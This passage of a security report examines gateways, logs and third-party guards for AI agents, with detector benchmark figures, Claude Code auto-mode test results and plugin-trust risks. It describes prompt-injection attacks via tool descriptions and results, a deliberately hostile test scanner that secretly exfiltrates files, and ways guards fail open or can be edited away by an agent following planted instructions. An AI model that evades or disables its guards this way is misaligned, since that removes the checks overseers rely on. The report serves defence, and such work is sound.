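A gateway also lets organisations respond quickly. Microsoft can slow down one client without ending its session, and it practises using the off switches in its gateway and clients.

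The drawback of a gateway is that it may hold credentials for many people and services. If 500 employees each connect four services through a gateway that stores their tokens, one break-in could expose 2,000 tokens. According to the joint guidance, agent systems already attract attackers because they collect sensitive data and secret keys in one place. A gateway adds to that concentration. A company can reduce the damage from a break-in by having the gateway request a short-lived token for each task and by running separate gateways for its most sensitive data.

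A gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. A local server that connects directly to the host, or an employee's unmanaged agent, can bypass it. The gateway can also become a single point of failure, so the company has to decide in advance whether work should stop if it fails.

### Logs that identify the person, agent and server version

A useful log entry ties a call to the person who started the task, the agent that made the call, and the exact server that received it. An invented entry might look like this:

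```json
{
  "task_id": "7f3a",
  "person": "ana",
  "agent": "invoice-assistant",
  "server": "mail-reader",
  "server_version": "2.4.1",
  "description_digest": "sha256:5be2...",
  "tool": "read_message",
  "arguments": { "folder": "Invoices", "message": 118 },
  "decision": "allowed by rule",
  "result_digest": "sha256:c77d..."
}
```

The task identifier links this call to the others in the same task. The first digest identifies the tool description that the model received, if the company kept a copy. The second digest can confirm whether a particular text is what the server returned, but it can't recover unsaved text. For a remote server, the version is only what the provider claims.

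The NSA recommends recording the exact values in every call, the identities involved and, where feasible, digests of the results. It also recommends sending these records to the company's existing security monitoring system. Microsoft leaves sensitive content out of its logs by default and masks any that it has to keep. A log of full email text would help an investigator, but it would also give attackers a second copy of the mailbox to steal. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full values for a few weeks and give only a small team access.

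The joint guidance also recommends that agents have no permission to write to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. Knowing which agent made a call is not enough to detect an attack. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses the agent's broad rights to approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made every call, and an investigator could spot the pattern only by linking the payments to what the tool had returned beforehand.

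Few developers seem to keep such records. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions and 53% restricted what the agent could access, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Microsoft itself was still "working toward" logging calls from end to end.

### Checking values and protecting messages

The NSA also recommends checking the values in every call. A server should reject missing fields, excessive sizes and values outside the expected range. The check should cover context as well, because a harmless-looking calculation could include an extra value that makes the tool open a file. Results need the same suspicion, even from servers that have passed review, since one tool's output often becomes the next tool's input. (Guards can inspect this content for attacks, with error rates of their own.)

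Encryption normally protects MCP messages in transit, but the protocol itself can't detect changes made at an intermediate point such as a gateway. The NSA suggests adding a digital signature, an expiry time and replay protection to sensitive messages. Without replay protection, an attacker who copies a valid payment order could send it again and trigger a second payment.

Signatures are an addition to MCP, so both the client and the server need software that supports them. Like signatures on packages, they don't help against a dishonest provider.

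### Controls against failures

The table covers a server whose code turns hostile, a server that misleads the model, and a thief who has stolen a token.

| Control | Hostile code | Misled model | Stolen token | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container and file limits | Strong for local servers | Little | Little | Data the server needs for its task; remote servers |
| Network limits | Partial | Partial | Little | Permitted destinations; remote providers |
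| Narrow, short-lived token | Partial | Partial | Strong | Anything within the token's scope |
| Permissions per tool | None | Partial | None | Misuse of permitted tools; direct use of the token |
| Human approval | None | Weak | None | Tired users; prompts that hide the effect |
| Separate sessions | Little | Strong | None | Shared files, pasted text and false results |
| Gateway | Partial for remote servers | Partial | Partial | Traffic that bypasses it; theft of its credentials |
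| Logs | Detection only | Detection only | Detection only | Harm done before anyone reads them |

These ratings are judgements based on how each control works. The experiments with people support the low rating for human approval, but the sources on containers and gateways describe designs and give no measured results.

Limiting the scope of tokens is a sensible first step for most companies. It restricts both local and remote servers, and it doesn't depend on the user paying attention or the model resisting manipulation. For local servers, containers are the next step, because they do more than any other measure in the table to protect a laptop from hostile code.

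The joint guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks and non-sensitive data, and extend their access gradually. Many developers already exceed these limits. Of the agent users Wu and colleagues surveyed, 49% worked on projects involving sensitive data and 38% on production systems.

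## How third-party guards work and how well they detect harm

A token that lets an agent send email can be used to send either an invoice or a stolen document. Software has to inspect the individual call to tell the two apart. A guard does this while the agent is running, whereas a scanner checks a server before installation.

### Where a guard can sit

A guard can run as a hook in the host. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name and arguments, according to Anthropic's documentation. For an MCP tool, it also receives the server's name and where that server was defined, such as in a plugin or the user's own settings. A hook that runs after the call receives the result. Hooks cover the host's built-in tools, such as shell commands, as well as MCP servers. But the documented input to these hooks doesn't include tool descriptions, so a poisoned description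 can reach the model unchecked. Hooks for tool calls also miss text that arrives without a call. For example, if Ana refers to a file with an @ sign in her prompt, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents directly.

A guard in a gateway receives the messages between hosts and servers, including the tool lists, so it can check tool descriptions as well as arguments and results. As with any gateway, local servers can bypass it, and it receives nothing about the host's built-in tools. It usually doesn't receive Ana's request either, so it can't check whether she asked for the email that the agent is about to send.

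The third option is a remote service that judges text sent to it by a hook, a gateway or another application. Claude Code, for example, can send each tool call to a web address and act on the reply. The service can judge only what the sender includes, such as a tool's description, a call's arguments or its result. To check Ana's mail for hidden instructions, it needs the text, so the company has to share private data with another provider.

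No guard in any of these places can track data after it leaves. A guard can check an invoice that Ana's agent sends to a remote bookkeeping server, but it can't check whether the provider keeps a copy. It also can't inspect what a local server's code does outside of tool calls.

### One call and its possible verdicts

Suppose Ana asks her agent to email the March invoice to a customer. The model writes a call, and Claude Code passes it to a guard before running it. The guard might receive the following, among other fields:

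```json
{
  "tool_name": "mcp__mail__send_message",
  "tool_input": {
    "to": "accounts@example.net",
    "subject": "March invoice",
    "attachment": "invoice-118.pdf"
  },
  "mcp_server": { "name": "mail", "source": "user" }
}
```

The guard looks for the recipient in the company's customer list and doesn't find it. It can then return one of these verdicts:

- **Allow.** The call normally goes ahead without a prompt. If the guard returns nothing, Claude Code applies its usual permission checks.
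- **Block.** The host cancels the call and tells the model why, so the model can try something else.
- **Ask.** Ana sees a prompt, with a label showing where the hook came from.
- **Rewrite.** The guard changes the arguments, for example by removing a bank account number from the message.

Asking makes sense here because the address may belong to a new customer. Rewriting the call has a hidden risk because any earlier check covered only the original. For this reason, Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to review actions, can refuse a call that a hook has changed.

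When several hooks return different decisions, Claude Code applies the strictest one. A second guard therefore can't undo the first guard's blocks, but it adds its own false alarms. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guards that can also return corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

Once the email has gone, a guard can still inspect the server's reply. It can withhold the reply from the model or add a warning to it, but it can't recall the email.

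### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

A fixed rule tests for an exact condition, such as a recipient outside an approved list. It gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can read it to see why it blocked something. But many security requirements are hard to express this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for Claude Code, with Claude Code's built-in controls. By an automated count, those controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, but human labels suggested the true share was much lower. The controls can match commands, file paths and web domains, but a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains.

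A company can write its own guard to detect text in the format of an access key, but that guard would miss a password in an ordinary sentence. There is little evidence on how often custom rules make mistakes. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested a system of written policies on only 16 tools and 20 scenarios, and says that more stable error rates would require a larger test.

A classifier is a model trained to sort text or actions into harmful and harmless. It usually produces a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the guard acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* describes two common types: small models built only to sort text, and general language models used as judges. It also reports a frequent complaint that guards work poorly in a company's own setting, where the text may differ from the training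 data.

Some guards combine the two approaches. Strathweb's *Introducing AgentGuard* describes a library that runs fast pattern rules first, then a small local classifier that takes about 8 milliseconds. A company can add a remote classifier and a language model as a judge. Because the faster checks run first, clear attacks never reach the slower ones.

*Agent Guard Plugins*, an unrelated package, installs as a hook in Claude Code and Codex and screens arguments and results. Its maker reports that the faster version takes about 18 milliseconds per check. One of its two models caught 87% of the attacks in a set of harmful prompts and flagged 1.6% of 500 harmless instructions. The other caught 71.5% and flagged 3.2%.

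These figures are a poor guide to how the installed hook performs. The maker measured them at a threshold of 0.5, but the hook blocks only at 0.85 by default, so it should catch fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms. The maker also has no separate test for instructions hidden in tool results, which are the main reason to screen those results.

### Independent tests of detectors

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on tool results, the text that a gateway filter would screen. Two sets of results came from the simulated settings AgentDojo (office work, travel and banking) and τ-bench (customer service). Liu replayed the correct tool calls to obtain harmless results, then planted instructions in the data and replayed the calls. A third set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code.

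The table gives false alarms at each detector's default threshold. To measure detection, Liu adjusted each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless items in that set.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
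| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo, where it even flagged a message confirming a password update. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the three sets, but its maker had trained it on text that resembled tool results. Liu concludes that detectors work on text similar in form to their training data.

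A published detection score therefore poorly predicts how a guard will perform on a company's tools. False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two simulated settings, and a company can measure them by running the guard on ordinary results from its own tools. Attackers who adapt to a guard lower its detection rate, so Liu treats the detection figures as upper bounds.

Tool descriptions may be harder to screen than tool results. *ContextLeak* (2026) tested detectors on 200 malicious and 200 harmless tool descriptions. The detectors raised few false alarms but missed most of the malicious descriptions. *ToolSafe* (2026) tested guard models on individual tool calls. Most did well when the user had asked for something harmful, but much worse when planted instructions had caused the call. Many also flagged harmless calls because of planted text earlier in the session.

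Liu did not test closed commercial services, but two other studies included the hosted Lakera Guard. In *BELLS-O* (2026), Lakera Guard detected 92% of the attacks in two sets of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model break its safety rules, and the open-source LLM Guard detected 52%. The two guards also flagged 41–64% of the harmless prompts in those sets. These prompts aren't tool calls, so the rates don't apply to agents, but they show that a guard with a high detection rate can raise too many false alarms to be usable.

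*ContextLure* (2026) measured how often attacks on an AgentDojo agent succeeded with different defences. The rate was 44.6% without a defence, 16.5% with Lakera Guard, a hosted service, and 6.2% with a local detector. A written instruction to the agent lowered it to 19.4%, almost as far as Lakera Guard did. The study gives no margins of error, so small differences between defences may not be real.

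A guard's benefit also depends on the model it protects. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested two small open models with a defence that marks untrusted text. Adding a detector cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 60% to 0% on the larger model, but only from 84% to 38% on the smaller one.

Some guards can add far more delay than the few milliseconds that makers of small classifiers report. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. One guard made safe tasks take about 20 times as long and another about 15 times as long, though most others added much less time. A 15-fold or 20-fold slowdown would rule a guard out for routine tool calls.

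### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode, the guard with the most published test results, is made by the host's developer rather than a third party. By November 2026 it was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

According to Anthropic, fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits to files in the project folder. Most other actions, including MCP calls, go to the classifier, which starts with a quick yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags a call, the classifier examines it again with step-by-step reasoning.

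The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so instructions planted in a result can't influence the classifier directly. But it also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a genuine result or invented it. A separate detector scans the results and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately vague tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The table compares its results with those from Anthropic and from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic.

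| Test set | Tester | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Anthropic | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Anthropic | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Anthropic | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | Anthropic | 11% | Not reported |
| Synthetic attacks in coding sessions | Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% before fixes | Not reported |
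| 253 actions on vague tasks | Ji and colleagues | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The 1,053 commands come from the study in which human testers refused only 13.6% of them. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison accepts that this improves on constant prompts but points out that 11% still got through.

The first stage, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls when used alone. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

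Ji and colleagues' tasks focused on this weakness. Of their 253 actions, 93 were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the 160 it judged, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The test also predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August. Even so, it suggests that auto mode is much better at recognising a plainly dangerous command than at judging what a vague request permits.

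Willison worries more about planted instructions. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a guard, so the test is little evidence of how much auto mode adds. A comparable review mode in Codex reduced the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is clearer evidence that a guard can help a more vulnerable model. OpenAI has since updated that mode.

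### Why most alarms are false

A guard with low error rates can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 calls, of which one is harmful. The guard catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average:

- Correct alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99
- Share of alarms that are correct: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.94%

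The guard raises about 100 false alarms for each true one. Catching every harmful call would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the 9,999 harmless calls. For half its alarms to be right, the guard could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless calls. None of the tests above was large enough to establish a rate that low. Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but that is consistent with a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%.

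Auto mode's published rates are 0.4% for false alarms and 17% for missed harmful actions. At those rates, the same 10,000 calls would produce about 40 false alarms, and 2% of all alarms would be right. If one call in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, about half of the original guard's alarms would be right. A guard is therefore much more useful on a risky group of calls than on all calls.

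The effect of a false alarm depends on the guard's verdict. If every flagged call goes to Ana as a prompt, she will see about 100 harmless calls for every harmful one, which can lead to approval fatigue. Auto mode returns a blocked call to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed. Auto mode prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The number of blocked calls is also a poor measure of a guard's value. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

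### Choosing between rules and classifiers

Fixed rules are enough when a company can state exactly what it permits, such as the suppliers an agent may pay, the folders it may write to and the tools it may use. Comparing tool descriptions with their approved copies is also a fixed rule, and it catches changed descriptions more reliably than the detectors in *ContextLeak*. In Ana's case, checking the recipient against the customer list stops an email to an unknown address, however persuasive the planted instruction was. For irreversible actions with few legitimate targets, a rule is better than any of the classifiers above.

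Classifiers help when nobody can write a complete list of rules. An agent that reads strangers' emails will meet planted instructions worded in ways that no rule covers, and shell commands vary too much for rules to catch every dangerous one. A classifier that catches 70% of these attacks is worth having if its mistakes only lead to a retry, but it shouldn't be the only protection for a payment.

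Using rules first also reduces false alarms. Suppose rules settle 9,500 of the 10,000 calls and leave 500, including the harmful one, for the classifier. With the same error rates, the classifier would raise about five false alarms instead of 100, and about 16% of its alarms would be right. The remaining calls are likely to be harder to judge, though. At the 31.9% false-alarm rate from Ji and colleagues' vague tasks, the classifier would raise about 160 false alarms. A company can find out its own false-alarm rate by having the classifier record verdicts for a few weeks before it blocks anything.

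## What must be trusted on a plugin platform for safety rules

Writing and maintaining guards takes work, so many companies will install guards written by others. Several platforms now distribute guards and rule sets the way marketplaces distribute tools. Companies must trust a guard more than most extensions because it has to see an agent's actions to check them. A malicious calendar server receives Ana's calendar requests, but a malicious guard may receive every request she makes and may also be able to stop or change them.

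### Three examples

Administrators of ContextForge, IBM's open-source gateway, add guards as plugins, each with a priority number and one of four modes, according to IBM's *Plugin Framework Specification*. In enforce mode, the gateway blocks a request if the guard flags it or if the guard itself fails. A variant of this mode ignores failures but still blocks flagged requests. In permissive mode, the gateway only logs what the guard flags, and in disabled mode the guard doesn't run. In *Securing AI Agents with 42 Built-in Plugins*, the blogger optml reports running 28 of the gateway's plugins at once, 18 in enforce mode and 10 in permissive mode. Some of the 42 plugins do jobs other than guarding, such as caching results.

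Guardrail Bridge is a plugin for OpenClaw, the personal agent whose marketplace is ClawHub. It checks each user message before the agent receives it, either by comparing the message with a list of keywords on the user's machine or by sending it to an outside provider.

HOL Guard runs on the user's own computer and checks actions such as shell commands, file reads and MCP calls. According to HOL's *Your AI can make mistakes. Guard stops the dangerous ones*, Guard supports Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, among other hosts. HOL, which calls itself a neutral consortium for AI agent standards, also runs a plugin registry and publishes a scanner that gives plugins trust scores. The local guard is free and open source, and HOL sells plans that add shared policies and dashboards.

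### Who may publish a guard

In ContextForge, the administrator decides which plugins to load, which can include the company's own code or a guard on someone else's server. The configuration has an author field, but whoever writes the file can enter any name. Claude Code plugins have the same weakness. Pluto Security points out that their manifest, the file that identifies a plugin, contains no signed authorship and no proof of the publisher's identity.

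ClawHub's listing for Guardrail Bridge shows the label "Audits: Pass", which is weak evidence because a user can't tell from it what the audit examined. The plugin is also available from npm under a separate name, and an audit on ClawHub doesn't cover that copy unless someone has compared the two. The published package contains a ready-to-run bundle and documentation, so a reviewer has to find the original source elsewhere.

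Attackers already take advantage of people looking for protection, as the malicious ClawHub skills that posed as security scanners showed.

### What rights a guard gets

A native ContextForge plugin is Python code that runs inside the gateway's process. IBM's older *Plugin Framework* guide says such plugins have "full access to gateway internals and context". They can also receive the HTTP headers that come with a tool call, which may include the user's access token. Some plugins can take over login and permission checks. So an administrator who installs even a simple word filter this way trusts its author with nearly everything the gateway holds.

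An external plugin runs as a separate MCP server and receives only what the gateway sends it. This is safer but slower. IBM puts the delay at 10 to 100 milliseconds for external plugins and usually less than 1 millisecond for native ones. In future versions, IBM plans to add plugin signing and make plugins declare the permissions they need, such as network or file access.

ContextForge's *CPEX*, a version of the plugin framework for use in other applications, can already restrict a guard's role. An "audit" plugin can observe a request but can't block or change it. A "transform" plugin can change it but not block it, and a "concurrent" plugin can block it but not change it. These roles limit what the framework does with the plugin's answer, but they don't stop the plugin's code from reading files or sending data elsewhere. CPEX can also run a plugin in a separate Python environment, but this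 only keeps software libraries apart and doesn't sandbox the plugin.

Guards inside a host can have broad rights too. A Claude Code plugin has the user's full permissions. Pluto Security tested Claude Code's newer function hooks and found that they could silently access secrets and that what they could do was not properly disclosed.

### CodeGuard, a security server built to turn hostile

*I built a security scanner that attacks you* describes a test of whether hosts would notice when a trusted security tool attacked its user. The developer wrote CodeGuard, an MCP server that looks for passwords and keys left in source code, checks software packages for known flaws, and suggests fixes. A hidden setting switched on one of three attacks. The developer ran CodeGuard on Claude Desktop, Cursor and Cline, using a private machine and simulated targets, and never put it in a marketplace.

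Two of the attacks used tool descriptions. One description changed after three normal uses, while the other contained hidden instructions from the start. Claude Desktop and Cursor warned the user about both. Cline gave no warning, although it showed the user the changed description. None of the three hosts carried out the instructions.

The third attack was in the server's code. CodeGuard offered a file-reading tool with the same name as one from the official filesystem server. When the hosts chose which tool to use, all three picked the official one. When the user asked for CodeGuard's tool, that tool returned the file and secretly sent part of it to a program standing in for the attacker. This worked in all three hosts, and none showed a warning.

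The developer reports one result per host and doesn't name the models, so the experiment gives no success rates. The result of the third attack is still convincing, because it matches what Zhao and colleagues found with ordinary servers. With CodeGuard, a reviewer would also see nothing strange in the access to files that contain keys, because a scanner that looks for leaked keys has to read them. The need for a user's request gives little protection, since people who install a scanner will ask it to scan their files.

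### What private text leaves the company

IBM's specification includes a sample guard that joins all the text values in a tool call and sends them to OpenAI's moderation service. If Ana's agent emails a contract to a customer and the contract's text is in the call, OpenAI receives that text before the customer does.

Guardrail Bridge offers remote checks from DKnownAI, which has an international and a Chinese service, and from Secra and Hidylan. If an employee accidentally pastes an access key into a message, the provider receives the key before deciding whether to block the message, unless something removes it first. The check itself can therefore leak credentials to another company. The keyword list avoids this because it works locally, but it catches only the terms someone has put on it. Different chat channels can use different methods, so a company could use keywords alone for its most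 sensitive channels.

HOL Guard makes its decisions locally, but users can connect a machine to the company's cloud service. According to HOL's *Local-first and optional cloud*, a connected machine reports its operating system, the AI tools that Guard protects, the installed skills and plugins, and the policy in force. It doesn't send command history by default. The report contains no documents, but it would help an attacker who knew of a flaw in one of the listed plugins. Users can reduce what is reported, except on machines that an organisation manages.

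A ContextForge administrator can reduce what an outside provider receives by first running a masking plugin, which replaces personal data with a placeholder. The provider then has less information and may miss a problem. Masking also changes the request itself, so it suits text that the tool doesn't need.

### Whose verdict wins

In ContextForge, plugins with lower priority numbers run first, and if an enforcing guard blocks a request, later guards never run. An investigator who finds no objection from a later guard therefore can't assume that it would have approved the request.

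The order also determines which version of a request each guard checks, because every plugin receives the changes made by earlier ones. Suppose a guard with priority 10 checks that Ana's email is going to a known customer. A plugin with priority 150 then turns a short name in the recipient field into a full address. If the plugin picks the wrong address, the email goes to someone the guard never checked. IBM's recommended priorities, 1 to 50 for critical security plugins and 101 to 200 for transformations, produce this order. ContextForge offers a way to avoid this in CPEX, where concurrent guards run after all the transformations and so check the final version.

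Other platforms also give priority to the stricter rule. On a machine that an organisation manages, HOL lets users add restrictions but not weaken the organisation's. Anthropic offers a plugin that reviews the code Claude writes, and says that a project's own files can add checks but can't turn off the built-in ones.

This approach stops a bad guard from approving what another guard has refused. A bad guard can still block all work, and if it has the right to rewrite calls, it can change a payment's recipient. A company should therefore let very few guards rewrite calls, and run its most important check after those guards.

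### Failing open and failing closed

| Guard and setting | What happens if the guard fails |
|---|---|
| ContextForge, enforce (the default) | The gateway blocks the request |
| ContextForge, enforce but ignore errors | The request continues |
| ContextForge, permissive | The request continues |
| CPEX, "fail" (the default) | The request stops |
| CPEX, "disable" | The request continues and the guard switches itself off |
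| Guardrail Bridge, default | The message goes to the agent |
| HOL Guard on a managed machine, cloud unreachable | The last valid restrictions stay in force |

By default, Guardrail Bridge waits five seconds for the provider to answer and lets the message through if no answer arrives. An attacker who could make the provider slow or unavailable would get messages past the guard, unless the administrator had changed the setting from "pass" to "block". The "disable" setting in CPEX is even riskier, because a single request that crashes the guard also removes it for later requests.

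A guard's own error handling can bypass the platform's setting. IBM's sample moderation guard catches errors from OpenAI's service and returns a signal to continue. The gateway receives a normal approval, so the request goes through even in enforce mode. An administrator can discover this only by reading the guard's code or by cutting off the outside service in a test.

Whether a guard should fail closed or open when its provider is down depends on what the agent is doing. A provider that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, a guard that fails closed stops the agent's work, while one that fails open lets it continue unguarded. The guard should fail closed for payments and deletions, where a few hours' delay usually does less harm than a mistake. It can fail open for searches in public documents, as long as someone gets an alert.

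### Who approves updates

Guards need frequent updates because attackers change their methods, but each update can also introduce a fault or a backdoor. ContextForge's configuration records a plugin's version for tracking, but this doesn't by itself prevent the code from changing. The operator of an external guard can change it without the gateway's administrator doing anything.

HOL's *Trust packet* reports that HOL's packages on PyPI, the public library of Python software, come with records of how HOL published them. Those records help guard against impostors but don't show that a second person read the changes. HOL released version 3.49.0 on 17 October 2026 with six merged changes from one contributor. Someone else may have reviewed them, but a customer should ask HOL. In September, HOL's security policy still listed only the 2.x versions as supported, so it is unclear what security support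 3.x users can expect.

Red Hat advises plugin maintainers to require two approvals for changes to sensitive files. It also recommends automated tests of what a plugin's maker promises. For example, if the maker of a guard says the guard never contacts the network, a test should fail if the guard does.

An update to the platform can weaken a guard that nobody has changed. Suppose an administrator wrote a single condition telling a ContextForge guard to run for the healthcare department and the patient records tool. Before version 1.0.0-RC3, the guard ran if either matched. Since that version, it has run only if both match, so other departments can use the tool without the check. IBM tells administrators to review their settings after this upgrade.

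Two cases from other security software show what a bad update can do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. No attacker was involved. The update changed the data that the software used to detect threats, not the program itself, so companies should test new rules as carefully as new code. In March 2026, attackers reportedly compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Developers often run such scanners in automated builds, where a compromised scanner may be able to reach passwords and publishing keys.

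A company can limit both dangers by installing each update on a few machines first and waiting before it updates the rest. This delays protection against new attacks, so the company also needs a faster process for emergency updates, with a named person who can approve its use.

### Whether an agent can change its own guard

Guardrail Bridge can keep its keyword list in a text file in the user's home folder. Its quick-start configuration turns on automatic reloading, so changes take effect without a restart. An agent with permission to edit that file could empty the list, perhaps by following a planted instruction. Hookify, the plugin that passed planted text to the model in Pluto Security's tests, also keeps its rules in text files. According to Anthropic's *Writing Hookify Rules*, users write these files in the project's `.claude` folder, and each file has a line that turns its rule on or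 off.

Qoris' *Knox • Security Plugin* claims that prompt injection cannot disable its guard for Claude Code because the guard runs in a separate process. This separation keeps the model from persuading the guard to allow an action, but it doesn't necessarily protect the guard's files. If the agent can run commands under the same user account, it may be able to edit the guard's settings or remove the plugin. Qoris can block such commands, but a buyer should test whether the agent can disable the guard before relying on it.

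The settings are safer somewhere the agent's account can't change them, such as on a separate gateway server or in a file that only an administrator can edit.

Guards can also interfere with one another. ContextForge lets earlier plugins pass information to later ones, and a native plugin can access the gateway's internals. One malicious native plugin could therefore mislead or disable the rest. Running the most important guard as an external plugin protects its code, though the gateway could still fail to call it.

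An attacker may be able to compromise a guard through the material it inspects. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex while they searched software for security flaws. Instructions planted by the attacker led to unauthorised code running on the machine. A guard that uses an agent to read suspicious files needs the same limits as any other agent.

### Trust scores and conflicts of interest

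HOL's scanner checks a plugin for problems such as exposed secrets, dangerous commands and unencrypted MCP connections. It combines the results into a trust score, and plugins that pass can display badges such as "Scanner Clean". The HOL Registry applies the same rules when it imports a plugin's description and other listing details.

HOL publishes the weights behind the scores and says it keeps trust separate from quality, so that a plugin doesn't look safe just because its paperwork is tidy. But according to its home page, the trust score also covers installability and maintenance, so a malicious plugin could gain points by being easy to install. Its author can also run the scanner privately and change the code until it passes.

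There is no sign that HOL charges for a score or a badge, but it has an indirect interest in awarding badges. It sells cloud plans and seeks sponsors, and a larger registry with more badges would make its products better known. The public rules limit favouritism because anyone can run the scanner and compare results. A marketplace that audits its own listings has a similar interest in approving them, because it needs extensions to attract users.

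A badge and a guard from the same company are also not fully independent checks. HOL's *Scanner quick start* explains that HOL builds the scanner and the guard from one code repository, and HOL's *Guard architecture* calls the scanner's evidence the guard's "trust core". An error in the scanner could therefore give a bad plugin a badge and lead the guard to trust it.

Before relying on any badge, a company should find out who pays the issuer and whether the issuer still gets paid when a plugin fails its review. An issuer that earns money only from approvals has a reason to be lenient, even if its staff are honest. The company should also check which version of the plugin the badge covers and whether the issuer publishes a notice when it withdraws a badge.

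### When a guard is worth adding

A guard is worth adding if, over the same period:

loss prevented > cost of the guard + (chance of its compromise × damage from that compromise)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a 4% chance each year of an agent leaking customer data, which would cost $1,000,000. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, and the guard would reduce it by half, saving $20,000. The guard costs $11,000 a year: $5,000 for the subscription, $4,000 for staff time spent on false alarms, and $2,000 for the expected cost of outages and faulty updates.

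The guard reads the traffic of every agent in the company, so an attacker who took it over could do $3,000,000 of damage. If the chance of that is 0.2% a year:

$11,000 + (0.002 × $3,000,000) = $17,000

This is less than $20,000, so the guard is worth adding. At a chance of 0.5%, the total would be $26,000 and the company would be better off without it. The break-even point is 0.3%:

($20,000 − $11,000) ÷ $3,000,000 = 0.003

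The chance of compromise is the hardest number to estimate, and a guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Reducing the damage from a compromise is more reliable. If the guard received only payment calls and ran in a container without network access, a compromise might cost $300,000. The break-even chance of compromise would then be 3%, provided the guard still prevented the same loss as before.

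A second guard has to pass the same test, but the first leaves only $20,000 of expected loss to prevent. If the second stopped a quarter of that, it would prevent $5,000 of losses and cost $11,000, before counting the risk that it is compromised. It would prevent even less if it tended to miss the same attacks as the first.

How much loss a guard prevents also depends on its detection rate in the company's own setting, which can differ greatly from the rate its maker reports. For example, the main evidence for Guardrail Bridge is a single demonstration in which it stopped an agent from revealing a key, and that doesn't show what share of attacks it would stop.

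### Open platforms or a few built-in guards

An open platform lets companies choose guards that suit their different needs. Anthropic's *Security Guidance*, the listing for its code review plugin, shows 241,800 installs, but the plugin looks for flaws in code and doesn't check whether Ana's agent may pay a given supplier. Outside developers can fill such gaps and may respond to a new attack before the host's maker does. With an open-source guard like HOL's, a company can read the code, change it, or keep using it offline. A guard from another company is also less likely to miss the same problems as the model's maker. The maker also has a commercial reason to keep interruptions rare.

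Open code protects a company only if a competent person reads it, and reads it again after each update. Many users will install the guard because it has a badge, without reading the code.

A guard built into the host is easier to justify because it adds no new company to trust. The host's maker can already see the agent's actions and change the software. The damage term in the calculation is therefore much smaller, although the extra code can still contain flaws. The customer also knows whom to ask when something goes wrong, but Anthropic's response to the Hookify report showed that asking doesn't guarantee a fix.

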